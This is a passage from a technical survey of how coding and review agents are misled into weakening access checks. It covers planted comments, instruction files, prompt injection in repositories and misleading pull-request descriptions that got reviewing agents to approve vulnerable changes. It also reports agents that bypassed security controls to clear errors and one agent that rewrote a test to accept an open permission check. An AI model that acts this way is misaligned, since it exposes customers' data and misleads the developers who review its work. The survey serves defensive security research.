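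In one of their projects, a payment service, AGENTS.md required the code to recheck the user's login token, which shows that the user has authenticated, before every sensitive operation. The researchers then added code comments opposing the rule. One was written as a friendly tip from a colleague, who said that the gateway had already validated the token and that checking it again wasted time. This comment combines a misleading statement with advice to act on it.

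The agents mostly kept the check. Haiku and Grok very rarely broke the payment project's rules, except in one Grok run that broke them on every task. GPT-5 mini also drifted much less when comments argued against the check than when they argued for it. Similarly, comments arguing for convenience had little effect in a second project, whose AGENTS.md forbade writing passwords into the source code.

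This is encouraging, but the AGENTS.md in the payment project was about 300 lines long and mostly concerned this one rule. It gave examples for 12 parts of the application and ruled out skipping the check to improve performance. The invoicing company might have a single line about ownership, or nothing. The agents were also adding new functions, which is a different decision from whether to keep an existing condition. The scoring only checked for the call that validates the token, so it would have missed code that made the call and ignored the result.

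Comments did defeat a protection in a third project, an analytics service whose AGENTS.md required the code to anonymise user records. Grok often exported the raw records after reading comments about lost accuracy, even though the rule allowed no exceptions. In at least one case it told the user, so a developer who read the message could have caught the problem.

The strongest effect went in the other direction. When AGENTS.md contained a rule to rely on the gateway and comments called for rechecking the token, GPT-5 mini increasingly ignored the rule, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. The rule was in the system prompt and the comments reached the model through its tools, so text with a lower-priority role prevailed over text with a higher one, apparently because it matched something the model already favoured. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent security concerns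 to exploit this tendency, but they did not test whether such a concern could lead an agent to remove an access check.

### Conventions in instruction files

A convention applies to every relevant task, including tasks the attacker did not foresee. If a line in the invoicing company's CLAUDE.md says that database queries should fetch records by number alone, an agent may follow it months later when it builds a page for credit notes. The line doesn't seem to conflict with the developer's request, because developers use instruction files for this kind of guidance.

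Instruction files usually enter the context with the user or system role, and training teaches the model to follow text in those roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data has the same effect even when nobody designed it to, because its conversations almost always show a model obeying its system prompt. A harness that gives an attacker's text one of these roles therefore gives it more influence over the model.

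Saebo and colleagues tested this indirectly when they reversed the rule in the payment project. The new AGENTS.md, written in the name of a performance team, instructed the agent to trust the gateway's result, never call the function that validates tokens, and add no extra authentication checks. Haiku and Grok mostly complied, writing payment code without a second authentication check even when comments in the code urged them to recheck the token.

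In the experiment, that file represented a genuine company policy, with no attacker involved. Relying on a gateway can be a reasonable design, so the agents were not clearly wrong to comply. But an attacker could write the same file for an application with no such gateway, and the agent could not tell the difference from the file alone. The experiment also tested only authentication, and an agent might be less willing to follow an authorisation rule that let customers see each other's invoices.

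In the reversed version of the password project, AGENTS.md required the agent to put the passwords of test accounts in the source code of an authentication system. Some of those accounts existed to bypass a second login step or a lockout after too many failed attempts. Haiku usually followed this rule unless comments objected to it. GPT-5 mini and Grok left the passwords out more often as the run went on, but the researchers think these models may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

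Haiku and Grok kept the token check when AGENTS.md required it and omitted it when AGENTS.md forbade it. Comments made little difference in either case. An attacker targeting models like these would gain more from changing the instruction file than from adding a misleading comment.

### Existing code that the agent copies

Coding agents learn a project's conventions by reading nearby code. If the developer asks for a page that shows credit notes, the agent will probably open the invoice page and follow its pattern. Suppose an attacker has contributed a receipts page that looks up each receipt by number without checking whether it belongs to the user. If the agent follows that page instead, the credit notes page will have the same flaw. The attacker has not given an order or made a false claim, and the developer might well have told the agent to follow the project's existing style.

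*XOXO* (2025) describes a subtler attack on coding assistants. The attacker edits code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable, to change what the assistant writes elsewhere. The edited code needs no flaw of its own, so its tests would still pass. Assistants automatically collect snippets from the project and send them to the model as a single block of text, without showing who wrote each one. They also use settings that make the model's output nearly repeatable, so an attack that works once is likely to work again.

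The attack in *XOXO* relies on actions with fixed prompt templates, such as completing code at a given point. When an agent chooses which files to read, the attacker can't be sure that it will read the edited code. But the lack of information about who wrote the code is just as much of a problem for agents.

Agents can preserve dangerous code even when there is no attacker. In one case collected by Bai and colleagues, an agent had to repair code that passed input to a system command. It added a length limit and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. Changing as little as possible is usually good practice, but here it left the vulnerability in place.

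Agents also leave out protections on their own. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao reports that the agent that produced the most working code on the SusVibes benchmark solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Hints about the relevant type of vulnerability raised the secure share by only about 3 percentage points and reduced the share of working solutions by up to 7. An attacker may therefore not need to plant anything very persuasive. Imitation is also hard to measure, because an agent that omits an ownership check after reading flawed code might have omitted it anyway. Telling the two apart requires comparing the result with the same task in a clean copy of the project.

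### How the developer's task changes the risk

The developer's request also affects how the agent treats a file. Zhu and colleagues ran 1,920 tests in 20 repositories they had poisoned, using Codex with GPT-5.4. They varied the task, the phrasing of the request, and the skills and rules that the developer supplied. They planted executable code in configuration or test files. If the agent ran it, the code would steal data by sending a system file to the attacker's server. These tests therefore measure whether an agent runs hostile code, not whether it accepts a hostile instruction.

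| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Agents setting up a project often treated its configuration with some caution. In the JavaScript project axios, the agent warned the developer about a strange installation script before running it. When the researchers asked it to run the tests in the same project, it treated a poisoned helper file as ordinary test code and ran it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the task changes how the agent interprets what it reads. That is plausible, but the type of file may explain some of the difference, because the hostile code was in a configuration file for the set-up task and in a test file for the testing task.

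The attack succeeded less than a fifth as often when the agent had to fix a bug as when it had to run the tests, although the planted code was in test files for both tasks. An agent that fixes a bug may run only a few tests, or none that include the planted code. Terse, indirect requests had a smaller effect, reducing the success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. In one example, the agent avoided the attack only because it did less testing.

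Adding security rules to ordinary skills produced more warnings without clearly preventing attacks. Agents warned the developer in 14.8% of runs with the skills and rules, compared with 10.5% when they had neither. The attack success rate was 22.3% with both and 22.6% with neither. Many warnings came after the hostile code had run.

The harness made a larger difference. Without extra skills or rules, the attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex, 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode, and 6.6% with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Some of this difference may be due to unfinished tasks. OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and the study recorded none completed by Claude Code in this setting, though that may be a measurement error. All the agents could act without approval, so the rates may be lower where a developer has to approve commands.

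The 8.6% for bug fixes is not an estimate of how often an agent would weaken an access check. The data theft attack needs the agent to run a file, which happens most when it runs tests. To remove the ownership condition, the agent has to edit the invoice code, which it does when it fixes bugs or adds features. The tasks that looked safest in this experiment could therefore be the riskiest for access checks.

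A late warning is also more useful in the invoicing case than in a data theft case. The developer can't get stolen data back once it has reached the attacker's server. But a weakened ownership check doesn't harm customers until the company releases the code, so a warning at the end of the session would still give the developer time to restore the check.

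## What weakened authentication and authorisation look like in code

A developer can't restore a weakened access check without noticing it, and the change may be a single line in a long diff. In the invoicing application, an agent could make such a change while doing what the developer asked.

### One deleted line

The function that answers Maria's request for invoice 1042 might look like this in Python:

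```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
        id=invoice_id,
        account_id=current_user.account_id,
    ).first_or_404()
    return invoice.to_json()
```

The `@login_required` line handles authentication by blocking anyone who hasn't logged in. The query handles authorisation by looking for an invoice that has the requested number and belongs to the user's account. If Maria requests another customer's invoice, the query finds nothing and the server returns a 404 "not found" error.

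Support staff also need to open invoices when customers ring with questions, but the staff don't belong to any customer account, so the query never finds anything for them. In the test for this case, Sam, a support worker, logs in and requests invoice 1042. The test fails, and the developer asks the coding agent to fix it.

Above the query is an old comment like the one in the previous section, in which someone falsely claims that the gateway checks who owns each invoice. It may be left over from an earlier design, or an attacker may have added it. An agent that believes it may delete the account condition, which seems only to lock Sam out:

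```diff
     invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
         id=invoice_id,
-        account_id=current_user.account_id,
     ).first_or_404()
```

All the tests now pass. Sam gets the invoice, Maria still gets hers, and the server still turns away a visitor who hasn't logged in. The relation $permitted(u, r)$ from the opening section makes the gap in the tests visible. Let $a(u)$ be the user's account, $a(r)$ the account that owns the invoice, and $s(u)$ true if the user works in support:

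$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Original code:} \quad & permitted(u, r) \iff a(u) = a(r) \\
\text{Company's intention:} \quad & permitted(u, r) \iff a(u) = a(r) \ \text{or} \ s(u) \\
\text{After the deletion:} \quad & permitted(u, r) \ \text{for every logged-in user } u
\end{aligned}
$$

The edited code treats Maria and Sam as the company intended. It departs from that intention only for someone who doesn't work in support and whose account doesn't own the invoice, such as Tom, a customer with a different account. If Tom logs in with his own password and requests `/api/invoices/1042`, the server sends him Maria's invoice, and no test makes that request.

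A correct fix adds an exception for support staff and keeps the condition for everyone else:

```python
query = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id)
if not current_user.has_role("support"):
    query = query.filter_by(account_id=current_user.account_id)
invoice = query.first_or_404()
```

*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), which presents a tool for finding broken access control, sets a strict standard. On every path a request can take through the code, a check must tie the requester to the particular item requested. The login check fails this standard because it doesn't involve the invoice. The corrected query meets it for customers, but only Sam's support role connects him to invoice 1042, so a reviewer should ask whether the company wants all support staff to be able to read every invoice.

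A fix can also be too strict. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) compares official patches with patches written by language models. One publicly reported vulnerability in the comparison, CVE-2022-4505, let users reach other people's appointments. The official patch blocked the reported attack but could also lock out an appointment's rightful owner. Gemini 3.5 Flash's patch avoided this by checking ownership in the database query. Users complain when they can't reach their own data but rarely when they can see too much, so bug reports like Sam's push developers and agents towards loosening checks even when no attacker is involved.

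### Other small changes

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, numbers each type of software error. *ABSENTIA* classes an invoice page without an ownership check as CWE-639. The table gives the closest CWE entry for this and other ways of weakening a check, each of which can fit in one or two lines of code.

| Form | Example of the change | Who gains access | Closest CWE entry |
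|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check | Delete the account condition from a query | Any customer | CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key |
| Widened role or scope | Require any logged-in user where the code required an administrator | Every user | CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization |
| Default changed from deny to allow | Give an unknown role the administrator's permissions instead of none | Anyone whose role is new or misspelt | CWE-636, Not Failing Securely |
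| Skipped signature check | Switch off verification when reading a login token | Anyone who can write a token | CWE-347, Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature |
| Skipped expiry check | Ignore the token's end date | Anyone who holds an old token | CWE-613, Insufficient Session Expiration |
| Test-only bypass left active | Turn on a test setting in the live product | Anyone who finds the shortcut | CWE-489, Active Debug Code |
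| Route moved outside the checking layer | Register an address before the login check | Anyone, without logging in | CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function |

The CWE entries overlap. For example, a route outside the checking layer would fall under CWE-862, Missing Authorization, if that layer checked permissions instead of logins. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), which describes a system of agents that search for vulnerabilities, groups CWE-639, CWE-862 and CWE-863 under broken access control and treats CWE-284, Improper Access Control, as the general category.

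Unsafe defaults are easy to miss because they affect only cases that nobody expected. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which a permission function gave administrator permissions to any user whose role wasn't in its table, although the documentation required the opposite. A test correctly expected the function to stop an unknown role from deleting anything, so the test failed. The agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, could not edit the function because the file was read-only. In both runs without earlier notes, it left the test alone. In both runs with a note from ten earlier repairs, which advised fixing the test and not the read-only code, it rewrote the test to accept the deletion. Nobody had planted the note, and sound advice from earlier tasks was enough to make the agent remove the only warning about an open permission check, though four runs are too few to estimate a rate.

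A login token is a piece of text that names the user and carries a cryptographic signature that lets the server check whether it issued the token. PyJWT, a Python library for such tokens, has an option that turns off signature checking, along with expiry checking unless the developer requests that separately. Developers use the option legitimately, for example to inspect a token while debugging. On a live server, it would let a stranger write a token with another user's name in it.

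Test-only bypasses often sit far from the login code. A project may contain a shortcut that speeds up tests by logging everyone in as an administrator when a setting called `TESTING` is on. Turning it on takes a one-word change in a configuration file, from `False` to `True`. Temporary code can also bypass authentication. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited public web applications that coding agents had built almost entirely. In one of them, the login function looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking a password. According to a comment in the code, the check would be added once the database had a password field, but the application went online without it.

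Moving a route can leave every line of code intact. Express, a web framework for JavaScript, runs functions in the order in which the program registers them. Suppose the invoicing company has an address for exporting all invoices:

```diff
+app.get("/api/invoices/export", exportInvoices)
 app.use("/api", requireLogin)
-app.get("/api/invoices/export", exportInvoices)
```

The export function now answers the request before the login check runs. A reviewer sees the same line removed and added back, which looks like tidying. When agents add a layer of access checks late, they also leave routes outside it. In another application that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent wrote an access-key check and applied it to a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers open.

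### A validation flaw in Strapi

In some applications, the code that protects private data contains no mention of users, roles or permissions. Strapi is an open-source content management system that stores articles and other material, which websites fetch by sending queries. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-56143*, versions from 5.0.0 up to but not including 5.5.2 did not sanitise query parameters for private fields when they arrived through the `lookup` operator. Sanitising a query means removing or rejecting the parts that the caller may not use. The exposed fields included administrators' passwords and password reset tokens.

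GitLab's *CVE-2024-56143* (2025) summarises the flaw as access to private fields by filtering. A filter can expose a field that the server never returns. If callers can search for articles by a hidden property of the person who last edited them, they can test a guess about that property by checking whether the search returns any results. With enough guesses, they can work out the whole value. Validation therefore has to cover the fields a query filters on as well as the fields it returns.

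The project's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *Strapi Allows Unauthorized Access to Private Fields via parms.lookup* (2025), warns that an attacker could gain full access to the Strapi installation. It rates the attack as easy to carry out over the network, without an account or any action by a legitimate user. The attacker would probably gain full access by obtaining a reset token, which lets its holder set a new administrator password.

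SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-56143* describes a fix that stops the `lookup` parameter from reaching the document service, the part of Strapi that reads and writes content, and adds explicit error handling. A later change that let outside `lookup` parameters through again would reintroduce the vulnerability. The diff would show a change to query handling, perhaps with a deleted error message, so a reviewer watching for edits to the login or permission code could miss it. Researchers have since used this flaw in an experiment on code review.

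*CVE-2024-56143* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies the Strapi flaw as CWE-639, the same as the invoice flaw. But the invoice page lacked a comparison between two accounts, while Strapi lacked a restriction on what callers could search by, so a reviewer who knew only the CWE number would not know which kind of line to look for.

### Two attempts before coding agents

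In November 2003, someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code, in the function behind `wait4`, which lets a program wait for another program to finish. The lines appeared to reject an invalid combination of options, but part of the condition read `current->uid = 0`. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that two equals signs would have tested whether the running program belonged to user zero, who can do anything on the machine, while the single equals sign made the program belong to user zero. In C, an assignment of zero also counts as false, so the error on the next line never occurred and the program continued with full privileges.

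Kernel developers noticed the lines while discussing a problem with that copy of the code. One said they looked odd, and another, Chad Kitching, asked whether they were an attempted backdoor. McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, agreed and admitted he had missed it. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the change never reached a release. The case is a good precedent for small diffs that weaken authorisation, since one missing character turned an apparent privilege test into a grant of privileges.

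A commit's author name and message can both be false, as the PHP case shows. On 28 March 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the source code of the PHP programming language under the names of its founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and another leading developer, Nikita Popov. Neither man had made them. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* reports that the commit message described the change as a typo fix, and adds that Git lets anyone put any name and email address on a commit.

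The hidden code would have let an attacker run commands on any server built from those files, according to CNCF's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server*. This backdoor did not weaken an existing access check. Other developers noticed the commits at once and removed them before they reached users. Finding out how the attacker had got in took longer. Popov at first suspected that someone had broken into the project's Git server, but *PHP's Git Server Compromised* (2021) quotes an early April correction in which he no longer believed this.

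Both attackers needed write access to the repository, and in the PHP case the supposed authors could say the commits weren't theirs. Prompt injection removes that clue because the commit does come from the developer's session, so an investigator would have to look at what the agent had read.

### How often agents omit checks without an attacker

A missing ownership condition may also be an ordinary mistake by the agent. Early evidence of such mistakes was thin. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that a scan of seven early prototypes built by coding agents found missing authentication checks among other flaws, but it doesn't report how often. Larger studies followed in 2026.

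Deng and colleagues' audit, which found the login without a password check, began with 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of both the commits and the code. Of these, 984 were publicly accessible web applications. The researchers picked 200 of these at random and had Claude Code and GitHub Copilot search each one for flaws, using two sets of instructions. They kept a flaw only if an AI-written commit had introduced it and two researchers agreed, after checking the code and the live site, that an attacker could exploit it.

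Of the applications, 64.0% had at least one broken access control flaw and 51.5% had an authentication failure. These figures count whole applications, typically with more than 8,000 lines of code, so the chance that any one edit weakens a check is much lower. Many of the builders probably had little programming experience, and a professional team working on an established product would likely catch more of these flaws.

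The researchers found that in 100 of the 1,186 cases, the agent had cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control, much as the invoicing agent did for Sam. In one of these, a login service was returning an error, so the agent added a separate login route with a fixed username and password in the code.

Deng and colleagues tested whether agents would repeat such mistakes by recreating the project as it stood before each of 70 flaws and asking for the same feature again. With GPT-5.6-Terra and a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs, or about a quarter. For flaws that had begun as a fix for a visible error, it came back in 13 of 27 runs. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these rates overstate the risk in ordinary work.

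Three other results from the same experiment matter when someone is trying to explain a weakened check:

- The researchers ran each flaw three times under each of eight set-ups. In 123 of the 560 combinations, identical runs gave different outcomes. One clean run that keeps the check therefore doesn't show that planted text caused its removal in another run.
- A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the overall rate from 25.7% to 45.7%. The researchers' explanation is that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. An honest developer's wording can evidently do a lot of damage.
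- In 90 of the 434 runs that brought back a flaw, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment.

An insecure instruction in the repository does not prove an attack. In the original audit, nine flaws arose because the agent followed written requirements. In what looks like a sincere mistake, one project's CLAUDE.md included an instruction to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character, so that the developers could publish the key with the code.

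Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested stronger models under controlled conditions. They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one, at three scales from single functions to much of the project. Six agents, including ones running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then rewrote the missing code from a specification that described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, then replayed an attack on it. The table shows the results for access control, pooled over all six agents.

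| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Code worked | Code worked and resisted the attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| CWE-639, user-controlled key | 7 | 98.4% | 19.8% |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | 9 | 95.7% | 20.4% |
| CWE-306, missing authentication | 2 | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | 1 | 83.3% | 5.6% |

About four in five of the working solutions to access-control tasks were open to the attack. Individual agents produced code that both worked and was secure on 12% to 25% of tasks. The total includes four cases of cross-site request forgery, a somewhat different problem in which another website sends requests from a logged-in user's browser. The last row is based on 18 attempts at a single vulnerability.

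These rates are also higher than a developer should expect in everyday work, because the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects and didn't tell the agents which security rule the code had to enforce. The agents also had to write a check from scratch. Deleting an existing condition is a different mistake, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents make it. But when their security experts read 120 failed runs, they found several of the forms described above. GLM-5.3 tended to allow access by default when the specification was unclear, and it wrote some checks that no other code called. GPT-5.6-Sol occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one.

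*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete Python services, similarly reports that models can write many individual functions but struggle with authorisation.

The consequence for an investigation follows from Bayes' rule. Let $W$ mean that the agent weakened a check and $I$ that its context contained an injection aimed at that check:

$$\frac{P(I \mid W)}{P(\neg I \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid I)}{P(W \mid \neg I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)}$$

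Suppose, for illustration, that an injection makes the agent weaken an access check half the time, that the agent does so by mistake in 5% of clean tasks, and that one task in a thousand contains an injection. The injection makes the bad edit ten times as likely, but only about 1% of weakened checks would come from an attack. If the agent made the mistake in only 0.1% of clean tasks, the share would rise to about a third. Unprompted mistakes therefore make attacks harder to spot, but less so as agents get better at access control.

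Other evidence can be much more informative than the edit itself. In the invoicing case, the session log might show that the agent read the comment about the gateway just before deleting the condition. That would explain the edit, but the developer would still need to find out who wrote the comment and whether it had ever been true.

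## How descriptions and commit messages bias the review of a diff

After the coding agent deletes the account condition from the invoice query, the change still has to pass review. Suppose a reviewing agent receives the diff with a description saying that support staff can now open invoices and that the gateway already checks ownership. The coding agent may have copied the claim about the gateway from the comment that misled it, or an outside contributor may have invented it. If the reviewing agent believes the claim, it will approve a change that lets Tom read Maria's invoices.

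The description is a misleading statement aimed at the reviewer. It contains no instruction and, unlike an override file, leaves the review rules in place.

### Why a reviewer reads the description

A diff shows what changed but not why. This one would look the same if the company had moved its ownership checks to the gateway and no longer needed the condition. To recognise the mistake, a reviewer has to know what $permitted(u, r)$ should be. The pull request metadata (the title, description and commit messages) may be the only written record of the change's purpose.

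Review tools give the model the diff along with text written by the person who proposes the change. According to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the open-source tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff. CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, also includes commit messages.

A reviewing agent can also accept a claim of safety without checking it. To check the claim about the gateway, the agent would have to inspect the gateway itself, as the coding agent should have done. Believing the claim requires no tool calls and makes the deleted line look redundant.

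Psychologists call it a framing effect when presenting the same facts differently changes people's judgement. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models that review code have the same weakness.

### Detection and false alarms in 497 files

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected the files affected by 250 real vulnerabilities, before and after the official fix. Three vulnerable files were missing from the source data, which left 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones. They asked six models whether each file was vulnerable, using five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, two suggested that the file had a flaw (one weakly, one strongly), and two suggested that it was secure (one weakly, one strongly).

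When the code came with a strong claim that it was secure, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 95.7% to 88.8% for Opus 4.5, and from 97.2% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

These detection rates are hard to interpret without the false alarms. With the neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 cleared only 12.0% of the patched files and flagged the rest. A program that flagged every file without reading it would detect 100% of the vulnerable ones. A better measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of file apart combines the detection rate $D$ with the clearance rate $C$, the share of patched files that the model calls safe:

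$$J = D + C - 1$$

$J$ is 0 for a reviewer that flags vulnerable and patched files equally often, and 1 for a perfect reviewer. For Opus 4.5, $J$ was $0.957 + 0.120 - 1 = 0.077$ with the neutral prompt and $0.888 + 0.288 - 1 = 0.176$ with the claim of safety. The table gives the same calculation for all six models.

| Model | Detected, neutral → "secure" | Cleared, neutral → "secure" | $J$, neutral → "secure" |
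|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 3.2% → 98.0% | 0.004 → 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 7.2% → 33.6% | 0.027 → 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 4.8% → 50.8% | 0.016 → 0.046 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 31.6% → 94.8% | 0.000 → 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 45.1% | 0.017 → 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 12.0% → 28.8% | 0.077 → 0.176 |

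The claim of safety made the models less likely to flag anything, but it removed more false alarms than real detections, so $J$ rose for every model. For Opus 4.5, the rise in clearance was statistically significant, but the fall in detection was not.

The models' explanations support this reading. When Opus 4.5 flagged a vulnerable file, it named the actual vulnerability 54.0% of the time under the neutral prompt and 61.5% under the claim of safety. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates shows that it correctly identified the flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the claim. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures are 41% and 44%. Most of the detections lost under the claim had therefore probably flagged a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. The strong claim also named the type of flaw it denied, which may have helped the models find it.

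The clearance rates understate the better models' performance. Alexopoulos and colleagues manually checked 240 alarms on patched files and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the original vulnerability. The share was 57.5% for Opus 4.5.

The framing is still harmful, because an attacker adds the reassuring text only to the malicious pull request, which makes the reviewer more lenient where it should be strict. The chance that Sonnet 4.5 calls a vulnerable file safe rises from 2.6% under neutral framing to 24.5%. But maintainers would not get the protection implied by the 2.6% figure in practice, because they would soon ignore a reviewer that objected to nearly everything.

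It is uncertain how far this applies to access checks. The files contained cross-site scripting, SQL injection and memory errors, and the models received whole files (median length 707 lines) instead of diffs. The claim of safety was also in the request itself, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's description.

### Author, task and earlier verdict

Shahriar and colleagues found the same shift in models' willingness to flag code with other kinds of context. They kept the code fixed and changed the prompt's description of its author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version. For instance, they described the author as either a principal security engineer or a new junior developer, and the earlier scan as having marked the code either safe or vulnerable. They tested eight models on 435 vulnerable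 C and C++ functions and their patched counterparts, and on vulnerable Python and Java code.

For each model and type of context, they subtracted the detection rate under the reassuring version from the rate under the alarming one, and did the same for the false alarm rate. Across the 48 combinations, the two differences had an almost exactly linear relationship:

$$\Delta \text{false alarms} \approx 0.994 \times \Delta \text{detections}$$

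The false alarm rate is $1 - C$, so $J$ equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If both rates rise or fall by the same amount, $J$ does not change. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that makes a model label code "vulnerable" more or less often without improving its analysis.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the C and C++ flaws when the prompt included an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" than when it included one of "safe", while GPT-5.2 detected 9 points fewer in the same comparison. The author's reputation changed Claude's results in opposite directions that cancelled out, so it showed no overall effect. Only the wording of the task shifted all eight models' results in the same direction.

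Context affected detection more for flaws that take reasoning to find than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The author's reputation, for example, changed detection by an average of 17 points for the first group and 9 for the second. A missing ownership check has no dangerous function or recognisable pattern, so it probably belongs in the first group, although Shahriar and colleagues didn't examine access checks separately.

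They also simulated a code review in which an attacker put reassuring cues into the pull request metadata. The combined cues made Claude miss 15.8% of the vulnerabilities it had found without metadata, compared with 33.1% for GPT-5.2, 45.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.2% for Llama 3.3. Telling the models to distrust the metadata reduced the share missed to 8.9% for GPT-5.2 and 5.9% for Gemini, but raised it to 24.6% for Claude.

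Some of the smaller figures may be noise. The measure counts vulnerabilities that a model first caught and then missed, so variation in its verdicts from run to run can only make the attack look more effective. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) considered a similar measure and found that harmless changes to the prompt flipped verdicts at similar rates.

### Why models check alarms more than assurances

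Models apply different levels of scrutiny to claims that code is safe and claims that it is dangerous. Liu and Gao showed this by giving models C and C++ functions along with notes from a program analyser. Some notes were true. The researchers falsified others, either by inventing a safeguard in a vulnerable function (a false assurance) or by denying one that existed in a patched function (a false alarm). The code of each function was enough to refute any false note about it.

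One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances that a check was present. False alarms about missing checks improved its results, raising the share of patched functions it cleared from 67% to 79%. The model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms, after going to the line and finding the check. It disputed possibly as few as 28% of the false assurances, and often repeated them as fact and moved on.

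To compare models that flag code at different rates, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction of its claim:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{assurance}} &= P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
\Delta_{\text{alarm}} &= P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
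A &= \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}
\end{aligned}
$$

They recorded their prediction that $A$ would be positive before running seven more models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and three versions of Qwen3.7. The mean of $A$ was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). On average, false assurances moved verdicts 0.11 towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 0.06 away from "vulnerable". False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points.

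The models could often catch the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model only to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Its main problem during a normal audit, then, was that it didn't check the notes.

The loss of accurate warnings may also have contributed to the drop in detection. Each false assurance replaced a true warning about the same operation, and detection did not recover when the researchers removed the assurances without restoring the warnings.

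These notes came from an analysis tool, which a model might trust more than a contributor's description. But the model could refute them by reading a single function, whereas the reviewer of the invoicing change can't refute the claim about the gateway without seeing it.

### Tests on working review tools

In their other experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran private copies of real review set-ups from 20 open-source projects. The reviewer was Claude Code for 17 known vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit for 16 others. For each vulnerability, the researchers prepared a pull request that undid the official fix, which the reviewer could have found in the project's history.

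With a bland description, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of the 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in the service, and rejected them when the researchers simulated a fix.

Crude attempts to influence the reviewer did not help. The researchers tried 264 pull requests with stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code. Only one did better than the same pull request with a bland description, and CodeRabbit rejected it in all five repeat reviews. Such claims could also backfire. Claude Code accepted one change with a bland description but rejected it when the metadata described the change as adding a protection that the code removed. In another case, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments."

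The researchers got 32 of the 33 changes accepted by refining the metadata for the particular reviewer. In repeat reviews of these pull requests, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. Chance explains little of this, because when the researchers resubmitted the rejected bland versions ten times each, Claude Code accepted 4% and CodeRabbit 8%.

One of the 32 was CVE-2024-56143, the Strapi flaw that exposed private fields through search filters. According to the description, an extra search condition can only narrow the records a user is already allowed to see. That is true, but an attacker can still learn the private value from whether the search finds anything. The reviewer accepted the argument and gave the change a perfect score for security. The 32 also included a flaw in Typebot of the same type as the invoice flaw (CWE-639) and a missing authorisation check in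 Fleet (CWE-862). These cases are the experiment's most direct evidence that metadata can get a weakened access check past a reviewing agent.

In the Claude Code tests, a researcher approved the agent's file operations and searches but refused requests to run code. A reviewer that can run the project's tests might catch more if those tests cover the removed check.

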